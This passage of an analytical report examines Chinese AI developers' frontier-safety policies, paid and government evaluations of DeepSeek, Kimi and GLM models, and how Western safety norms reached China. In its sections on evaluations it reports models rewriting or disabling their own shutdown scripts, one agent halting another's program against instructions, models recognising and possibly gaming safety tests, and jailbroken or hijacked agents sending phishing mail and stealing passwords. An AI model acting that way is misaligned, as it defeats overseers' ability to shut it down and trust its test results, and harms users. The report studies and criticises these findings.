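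K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Its one success in ten suggests that it could attack a small, poorly defended company if someone told it to and gave it initial access. This doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

A capability gap also gives less protection over time. UK AISI has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The Decoder reports that AISI warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models' growing hacking ability.

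If DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 today, the model would be L1 in every area under the company's new policy, because it trails the best open model in all of them. It would therefore need no red-line analysis, even though its safety scores fall sharply under attack. The marginal-risk argument justifies this only if the stronger open model is about as easy to misuse and to run.

### How independent was Concordia's assessment?

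DeepSeek paid for the assessment, at a fee the two sides had agreed in advance, but had no say over the tests or the findings. According to Stan, co-author Cheng Yuan told the South China Morning Post that independence is "key in raising trust in evaluation results".

These terms deal with the most obvious ways a client could influence a report, but not all of them. DeepSeek chose both the tester and the model. It had released the model more than three months before the report came out, so a bad result could embarrass DeepSeek but not delay the release. Concordia also does consulting work, so it has a reason to want DeepSeek and other developers as future clients. It helped write the red lines that DeepSeek's policy refers to, and it has worked with Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models.

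Concordia published the shutdown result prominently and reported that V4 Pro was clearly worse than other models at avoiding harmful persuasion, so its findings don't appear biased in the client's favour.

Concordia also cites its experience. In 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of twenty organisations to attend a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. The office considered experience in testing models, but its choice does not certify that Concordia is independent. The best check would be for another group to repeat the main tests on the public weights without payment from DeepSeek.

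### The shutdown tests

The most widely reported number comes from a test in which V4 Pro worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off once it finished a task. V4 Pro rewrote such scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one case the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

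These are shares of test cases designed to bring out the behaviour, so they don't show how likely V4 Pro is to resist in ordinary use. Faisal also notes that Concordia's public summary doesn't give the number of cases. If there were only 25 of each kind, the result would be ten rewritten scripts against three, and a difference of that size would come up by chance about one time in twenty. With several hundred cases, there would be no serious doubt that the guardrails had an effect.

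A month earlier, on 27 October, Reuters had reported similar findings from a separate study of a different model in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of agents built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access. Fangcun used the public interface between 4 and 25 October. DeepSeek released this version only on 17 October, so the earlier runs presumably tested older versions for comparison.

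In 39% of tests, V4.1 Flash responded to a warning of imminent shutdown by disabling software intended to shut it down, according to AsiaOne. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the figure dropped to 2%.

The 39% is close to Concordia's 40%, but the two groups tested different models in different ways, so the match may be a coincidence. The drop to 2% suggests that the model wasn't trying to preserve itself, since a model that valued its own survival would presumably resist an explicit instruction too. Fangcun's explanation is that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". In another long task, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

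That explanation makes the behaviour less sinister, but it could still cause harm. An operator may forget to include the instruction, and 2% is a lot for an agent that runs thousands of times a day. In the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that offers developers models from many companies.

### What it means when a model recognises a test

Both groups warned that the models often seemed to realise they were being tested. Faisal reports that 80% of the unguarded runs in Concordia's shutdown test showed signs of this.

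If the 80% and the 40% refer to the same runs, at least half of the rewritten scripts came from runs in which the model showed signs of recognising the test. In 100 runs, for example, V4 Pro would have rewritten the script in 40 and shown no sign of recognition in only 20. It could have rewritten the script in anywhere from none to all of those 20, and the other rewrites would have come from runs with such signs. The rewrite rate among runs that the model took to be real matters most for ordinary use, but these two percentages are compatible with any rate from 0% to 100%.

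Recognizing the test could make the 40% figure too low, because a model may behave better when it identifies a likely safety test. It could also make the figure too high, because the model may treat the situation as a story or a puzzle and do something dramatic that it wouldn't do in a real company's system. Concordia treats the finding as an early warning and advises caution in interpreting it, which seems right.

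The difference between the rates with and without guardrails may be more reliable than either rate alone, unless the guardrails changed how often the model recognised the test.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' ability to recognise tests recently rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu a test developed by Anthropic, with fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for recognition, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

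Neo Research published its figures in June, before the August version of V4 Pro came out, and used a different test. The difference between its 17% and Concordia's 80% may reflect the new version, a shutdown test that is easy to recognise, or both. A small public audit of Kimi K3 by Anzen Research found that the model almost always recognised it was being tested, even in cases where it did nothing wrong.

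As models more often recognize that they are being tested, both good and bad results become harder to trust. If a model passes every test of deception, its developer may have learned mainly that it behaves well in tests. This affects tests of knowledge less, because a model that can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure in a test can also do so outside it. A low score on these tests is less conclusive, since a model could hold back on purpose.

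### The American government's tests

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

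CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an outsider gets an AI agent to work against its user. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

CAISI's next two evaluations concerned capabilities more than safeguards.

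| Published | Models | Safeguard results | Other main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Weak against jailbreaks and hijacking | Behind American models, especially in software and hacking |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | None reported | Only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | None reported | About eight months behind the frontier |
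| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mixed | Probably the most capable open model when released |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Did not prevent offensive hacking work | Well behind the best American models at hacking |

CAISI also measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points tested, compared with 7% in English. These results don't show whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

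The GLM-5.2 results show progress on safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. Automated attacks tailored to the model did succeed. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models tested, but fewer than the American closed ones.

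But GLM-5.2 never refused to develop a working attack when the task did not sound openly malicious. Its safeguards apparently respond more to a stated bad purpose than to the danger of the work itself, and a real attacker has no reason to state the purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the safeguard tests, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

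### Could a rival government's tests be selective?

There are good reasons to be suspicious of CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models. When CAISI published the first one, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Trump administration's AI plan tells CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI says its work helps advance American leadership in AI. Others have used the results politically, including a writer for Just Security who cites five CAISI reports on Chinese models while arguing that the United States should act directly to "degrade China's AI developers".

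An evaluator can be selective without inventing anything, for example by choosing benchmarks that favour its own side or publicising only the bad results. CAISI (2026) addressed the first problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to its benchmarks in advance. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, which it probably would not have done if its evaluations were pure propaganda. V4 Pro cost less to use than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks, and CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with better resistance to hijacking.

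The comparison of safeguards is more open to criticism because, in the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested American models with the filters their developers run for the public, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially for safeguards. It also ran DeepSeek from downloaded weights in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

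This comparison is fair for a hospital choosing between an American service and a Chinese model run on its own computers, because that is the choice CAISI tested. It is less relevant to someone using DeepSeek's chatbot, which has filters. To compare more fairly how well companies train their models, CAISI could report results for open American models such as gpt-oss separately and run them the same way as the Chinese models.

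Running the weights directly also keeps a hosting provider's behaviour from affecting the results. Anzen Research found that some of Kimi K3's refusal scores reflected the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

Concordia, a Beijing group that took money from DeepSeek, and CAISI, which works for a rival government, both found that DeepSeek's models become much less safe under attack. Because the two testers have different interests, their agreement is better evidence than any single report, and national bias is unlikely to explain it. They tested different versions by different methods, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Most of the public evidence on whether Chinese safeguards are worse than American ones, and by how much, still comes from American testers.

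## Did Western practice spread to China, or did separate norms form?

Both happened. Most of the ideas in Chinese developers' recent safety documents, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and using the results to decide whether to release them, appeared first in the West. Chinese institutions shaped who makes that decision, and some of DeepSeek's rules for open weights are new. Neither Western influence nor these local differences explain the timing. Chinese companies knew about Western frameworks for years before they published anything comparable, and the most detailed documents came only in 2026, when their models had become very good at hacking.

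### Three explanations and how to test them

The simplest explanation is that practices spread from Western laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, the Seoul commitments set them out in a shared text, and Chinese companies followed. Alternatively, Chinese institutions may have developed their own norms from older domestic practices such as ethics review and industry pledges. Or developers in both places may have responded separately to the same cause, such as a jump in what models can do or a foreign law that applies to all of them.

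| Test | If practice spread from Western laboratories | If norms grew in China | If there was a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Distinctive Western terms | Terms from Chinese law and policy | Similar subjects in different words |
| Timing | Soon after Western documents or summits | After Chinese rules and guidance | At about the same time in several countries |
| Risk areas | The Western list, including its less obvious items | Content safety and social stability first | Whatever the newest models do dangerously well |
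| Form of governance | Safety officers and published frameworks | Ethics committees and reports to ministries | Different in each country |
| Trigger for a restriction | A capability threshold set in advance | A legal breach or an official instruction | An alarming test result |

The explanations overlap. A Chinese company that followed European rules for legal reasons would also adopt practices that Western laboratories developed, because those rules draw on the laboratories' frameworks. A foreign idea can also reach a company through a Chinese institute that has reworked it.

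Small details are better evidence of copying than broad similarities. Anyone worried about catastrophic misuse of AI will think of cyberattacks and biological weapons, so two documents that cover both may have been written independently. A shared technical term, or a shared item that one of the documents could easily have left out, is less likely to be a coincidence.

The AIIA commitments show why no single test is enough. Language close to the Seoul text spread to them in 2024, but they include no threshold and no promise to hold a model back.

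### DeepSeek's vocabulary and the EU Code of Practice

DeepSeek's policy is the best case because it is detailed enough for all five tests. According to IThome, DeepSeek opens by noting that people call these dangers either systemic or frontier risks, and chooses "systemic risk" for both. "Frontier" would have been the obvious choice for a company copying the Seoul text. "Systemic risk" is the legal term in the EU's AI Act, which uses it for large-scale harm from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. DeepSeek similarly refers to risks from its models' "high-impact dual-use capabilities" (translated from the Chinese).

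DeepSeek probably didn't get this usage from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework, whose first version used the term more narrowly, though version 2.0 may have changed this. The title of the test that Concordia AI published about a week before the policy also used the term in DeepSeek's sense.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter over nine months, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess.

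| Feature | DeepSeek's policy | EU Code, safety chapter | Shanghai and Concordia framework, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General term | Systemic risk | Systemic risk | Frontier risk |
| Hacking | Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological |
| Influence on people | Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | Large-scale manipulation |
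| Control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| When a model needs closer review | It matches the best open model in a risk area | It reaches a risk tier that the developer has defined | It crosses a yellow line |

Harmful manipulation is the most informative match, because a developer could easily leave it out. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a developer were certain to choose hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, and then picked a fourth area at random from seven candidates, it would pick manipulation one time in seven. The match is therefore modest evidence of a link between the documents. It is weaker still because Chinese regulators have long worried about anything that could steer public opinion, and a Chinese company might have listed manipulation for that reason without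 reading any European document.

DeepSeek's account of where risk comes from matches the Code more closely. Liu reports that DeepSeek attributes systemic risk to a model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, the resources it can call on and the setting in which people deploy it. The Code has almost the same breakdown, with capabilities, propensities and "affordances" (what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools). The Code also calls for signatories to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and DeepSeek's rule for its most capable models depends on one. This match would be weak evidence by itself, because engineers also use safety margins for bridges and aircraft. Together, though, the similarities make it likely that whoever drafted DeepSeek's policy knew the Code or something based on it.

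We can't tell whether Western practice spread to China or separate norms formed. A public draft of the Code already had the same four areas in March 2025, four months before the first Shanghai framework, so the framework's list could have come from that draft. DeepSeek could then have taken the list from either document.

### When the EU duties began and whether they reach DeepSeek

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include DeepSeek's R1, but V4, released in April 2026, had to comply from the start.

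The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based and even if it publishes the weights for free. Open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk.

DeepSeek's heavier duties therefore depend on whether one of its models counts as a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

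training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word fragment × word fragments in the training data

DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. R1 added comparatively little. V4 is larger, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It is unclear whether it has designated any DeepSeek model.

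If a DeepSeek model qualifies, the company must evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its safety chapter as a set of practices that developers can rely on to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and DeepSeek could comply in another way. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

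European law may have influenced the language of DeepSeek's policy more than the decision to write one. The policy appeared four months after enforcement began, and its vocabulary is consistent with European influence. But it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Code names explicitly and which a company writing for European regulators would be unlikely to leave out. Under the Code, signatories also send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no such reports and no reference to the Code.

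ChinaTechNews notes that under the policy, European customers may still need to test downloaded models themselves before using them in high-risk applications, because DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses.

### A Chinese committee with a new job

The ethics committee is the most clearly Chinese part of DeepSeek's policy. Its minimum of seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs, matches China's ethics review rules. By contrast, Anthropic gives one executive responsibility for its scaling policy, and OpenAI has an internal safety group that advises its leadership. DeepSeek's committee is unlikely to have come from either model.

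DeepSeek has given an ethics committee a decision familiar from Western frameworks, whether a model is too dangerous to release. Chinese law already expects many AI companies to have this kind of committee, but the task doesn't come from Chinese ethics rules, which don't mention open weights or set a level of hacking ability at which a company must stop and think. A company that needs an ethics committee anyway can more easily give it another task than set up a second one, and officials will recognise the result.

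Yicai Global describes DeepSeek's committee as newly established. The ethics rules had been in force for three years by then, so DeepSeek either had another arrangement before or was late to comply. The committee may also lack the permanent outside members that the rules require.

### Where the red lines came from

DeepSeek's policy refers to the Shanghai framework's categories for its red lines, the only element the company is known to acknowledge borrowing. Here a Chinese company followed a Chinese document, though it used comparisons with rival models instead of the framework's yellow lines.

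The Shanghai framework also drew on foreign work. Elmgren and colleagues write that Shanghai AI Laboratory built on global best practices, and that it ran its 2025 risk tests with Inspect, testing software made by the British AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese tests were getting closer to British and American ones in the risks they studied and the methods they used. The red lines go back at least to the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a list that can't sensibly be credited to either side alone.

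The red-line categories in DeepSeek's policy come from a Chinese framework that had already absorbed foreign methods. A simple count of the policy's Western and Chinese features is therefore misleading.

### What is new in the rules for open weights

Some of DeepSeek's ideas about open weights have Western precedents. Meta published a framework in February 2025 that covered open releases. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They compared this copy with the best open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. DeepSeek's two reference points, the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, are similar.

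OpenAI's test was stricter in one respect, because it included retraining the model to show what a determined attacker could do. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention this step.

DeepSeek has now made such comparisons a standing rule for every model it wants to publish, with separate approvals for releasing the weights and for putting the model on its website. Under the policy, DeepSeek also considers the benefits of a release, such as the safety tools that others can build with an open model.

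ChinaTechNews describes the policy as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open-weight distribution. That description is fair if it counts only policies that bind a single developer, but the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Zhipu also covers open-weight distribution.

Relative thresholds also have a Western precedent. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must decide to make this exception and explain it publicly, whereas requirements relax automatically under DeepSeek's tiers.

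These differences probably reflect business strategy more than national culture. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so they have had little reason to write detailed rules for publishing them. DeepSeek needs such rules because it publishes its best models. An American company that built its reputation on doing the same would also need rules for publication, and might well copy DeepSeek's.

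### How the ideas could have reached China

A small group of Chinese scientists had been concerned about AI safety since the late 2010s, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of China's AI safety institute. Senior Chinese figures then took part in the Bletchley summit and signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The study concludes that this made safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth.

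The summits influenced governments and institutes more than companies. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul but missed the deadline to publish its safety framework. The clearest product of the summits is CnAISDA, the consortium that presents itself as China's AI safety institute. Elmgren and colleagues report that its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory both belong to it, so the people who meet foreign safety institutes work alongside those who write guidance for Chinese developers.

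Scientific dialogues have spread more specific ideas, and one of them produced the Beijing red lines. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted discussions with foreign experts on how to verify AI agreements and on systemic risks from AI agents. Elmgren and colleagues think many in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time. Politics has made these exchanges harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't ban scientific discussion, but it will probably make Americans more cautious about taking part.

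Access to foreign markets gives companies a more direct reason to change. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes an unprecedented wave of regulatory scrutiny after DeepSeek released R1, including from data protection authorities. But testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't address a regulator's objection to sending users' data to China. This pressure could therefore explain a better privacy policy more easily than a policy on weapons and loss of control.

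Customers abroad could have a similar effect. Hale (2026) reports in *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* that American companies were moving to DeepSeek as American AI became more expensive. Customers who choose DeepSeek for its price may not ask much about catastrophic risk. A bank or hospital would ask more, and its lawyers could review a published policy. However, there seems to be no public evidence that a customer's request led DeepSeek or Tencent to publish anything.

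Ideas can also spread without meetings, since Western frameworks and testing software are free to download. Chinese researchers could read Anthropic's policy on dangerous models the day it came out. Published material is probably the most important channel and the hardest to document.

### Concordia AI as a go-between

Concordia AI was involved at almost every step. It supported the Seoul commitments, co-wrote the Shanghai framework that DeepSeek's policy refers to, and wrote another framework with Zhipu. It tests models for pay, including DeepSeek's, and advises clients. It also runs a platform that monitors risks from frontier models, which Concordia AI describes as the first in China run by a third party. Its newsletter and annual reviews are among the main English sources on AI safety in China, and the preceding sections often rely on them.

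An organisation like Concordia can spread ideas quickly. Its staff know the Western documents, can explain them to a Chinese company in terms the company can use, and can test whether the company's model meets them. Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, co-wrote both the joint framework with Zhipu and the paid assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The assessment's five risk areas match the four in DeepSeek's policy, which combines biology and chemistry. Nothing published shows that Concordia helped write the policy. The areas may match because DeepSeek gave Concordia the list, or because both used the Shanghai framework.

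Concordia's many roles make convergence harder to measure. If three Chinese documents list the same risk areas, but one organisation worked on two of them and the third cites its work, they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to a broad consensus. Concordia's roles also affect its reporting. It knows the field well and has published criticism of Chinese companies, including a client, but it has an interest in showing that AI safety in China is making progress. Points that matter a great deal are worth checking against other sources, but for many points there are none in English.

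### The case for convergence

In January 2025, Singer made the main argument that Chinese and Western companies were converging. Singer cited the close match between the AIIA and Seoul texts, and saw a familiar pattern in which China launches its own version of a policy idea, in the Communist Party's language, before accepting an international one. China often does this because an idea lasts longer there if people can trace it to Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before joining the Bletchley Declaration.

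This argument explains why a Chinese company might sign a domestic text and ignore a very similar foreign one. But if similar wording is a sign of convergence and different wording is just the same norms reworded for a Chinese audience, hardly any document could count against the argument.

Companies' behaviour is a better test than shared language. The two Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit presented no frameworks there, so in the short run the shared language poorly predicted what companies would do. DeepSeek's policy, which came almost two years later, is much stronger evidence for Singer's view because it sets conditions for release, which the AIIA text did not.

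In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest more cautiously described the process as "organic diffusion of best practices through locally grown institutions". This description fits DeepSeek's policy well. They also warned against mistaking progress from a low starting point for a high level of concern or action.

### Are the commitments only symbolic?

The same article has most of the evidence for the sceptical view. When it came out, none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had kept their promises. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, which is odd for an organisation meant to influence Chinese developers. It mainly gave China a voice in international discussions. In both domestic and foreign policy, frontier safety came second to developing AI and spreading its use.

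Liu raises a doubt about DeepSeek in particular. Companies write these policies themselves, and nobody knows whether they will follow them when safety conflicts with profit.

A reader who replied to Elmgren and colleagues called their article "highly misleading" and pointed out that DeepSeek and other large companies had reported on the AIIA commitments within seven months of signing. This is a weak answer to the charge that the commitments were symbolic, because the published reports were too general to check.

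Later events are better evidence of whether these policies are purely symbolic. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Tencent removed hacking material that would have made Hy4 more useful to some customers. Both companies gave something up, which a purely symbolic policy would not require, although Zhipu's delay was only two weeks. DeepSeek's policy has not yet been tested in this way, and won't be until the company builds a model that customers want to download but that it should withhold under its own rules.

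Symbolic promises can also become more than that, as the AIIA's earlier pledges did when they fed into binding regulations.

### Should Chinese governance be judged by Western forms?

Others would object to the comparison itself, because China had industry pledges, ethics reviews and scientists worried about AI safety before any Western company published a framework. Chinese companies also answer to the state much more directly than American ones do. On this view, judging Zhipu by whether it has published a framework makes as little sense as judging Anthropic by whether it has filed with the Chinese internet regulator.

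Domestic politics also shapes Chinese AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a cycle in which the Party promotes technology for growth when it sees China as technologically weak and tightens control when it sees China as strong. DeepSeek's success restored some confidence in China's technological strength. The proposed export controls of October 2026 and the plans for faster AI legislation fit this pattern and can be explained without the influence of Western laboratories.

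But the cycle is mostly about state control, often for ideological reasons. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek would test whether its model helps people make chemical weapons, or promise to withhold weights that the government has so far let it publish. Official Chinese guidance on severe risks draws on foreign work, including examples from American laboratories.

An ethics committee can do the same job as a safety board, and a confidential report to a capable regulator could protect the public better than a vague framework on a website. It is therefore fairer to compare what the arrangements achieve than what form they take. The main questions are whether the company set a limit before it saw the results, whether someone can stop the release, and whether anyone outside the company can check.

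By these standards, DeepSeek now has the first two in some form, though its limits rest on expert judgement. Outsiders can check only part of the third. A Chinese regulator might be able to check more, but the public rules don't require it to examine these risks in any depth. Western practice also has weaknesses by these standards, since many companies publish a framework and then judge for themselves whether they kept to it.

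### Why the detailed publications came only in 2026

The companies have given some reasons. DeepSeek cited growing research suggesting that frontier models may already be capable of large-scale harm. Zhipu wrote that its model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. Tencent presented its changes as a more responsible way to train and release models. These explanations may be incomplete, since companies seldom admit to acting because of a regulator or a rival.

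Developers may also test for frontier risks well before they publish a policy on them. In September 2025 DIGITIMES, citing a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources, wrote that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of such risks. Nobody outside the company knew what it covered or when it took place. If the report is right, DeepSeek was testing for frontier risks more than a year before it published its policy.

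Experts told the press that a company might keep such results to itself because the Chinese authorities watch closely for threats from AI, and to avoid damaging confidence in the market. Sarah Sun, who runs AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to help them raise money. These explanations are informed opinion about the industry, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them.

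Everything else is inference from dates. Several pressures on Chinese developers increased within a few months of each other:

- The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the same month Zhipu announced GLM-5.3.
- China's standards committee published much more detailed guidance on loss of control in September.
- The government proposed export controls in October. As The Straits Times column notes, start-ups and research institutions around the world had come to depend on Chinese open models, so developers had a lot to lose if Beijing restricted them.
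- In November OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, according to Liu.

A company that wants to keep publishing weights has a good reason to show Beijing that it can decide responsibly which ones to publish. DeepSeek may also have been thinking of investors. Yicai asked in a 19 November headline whether the company had completed a funding round of about 100 billion yuan with 31 backers. If Sun is right about why American companies publish risk reports, DeepSeek had the same motive by then. There is no direct evidence that either motive influenced DeepSeek.

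The American announcements in November probably came too late to shape what DeepSeek wrote. On 30 November, three days before the policy appeared, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for considering a speed limit on AI that improves itself. DeepSeek had by then set up a committee, written a twelve-page summary of a longer framework and paid for an outside assessment of a model from August. The announcements could have affected when it published, but the work must have started earlier.

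Rising capability is the most convincing general explanation because it fits companies that otherwise have little in common. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, Tencent signed only the AIIA commitments, and Moonshot signed neither, yet all three restricted hacking abilities in some way between August and November 2026. If the commitments had been the main cause, Moonshot would probably have acted differently from the other two. European law doesn't easily explain the pattern either. It covers biology and loss of control as much as hacking, but the companies acted first on hacking, the danger their own models had made hardest to ignore.
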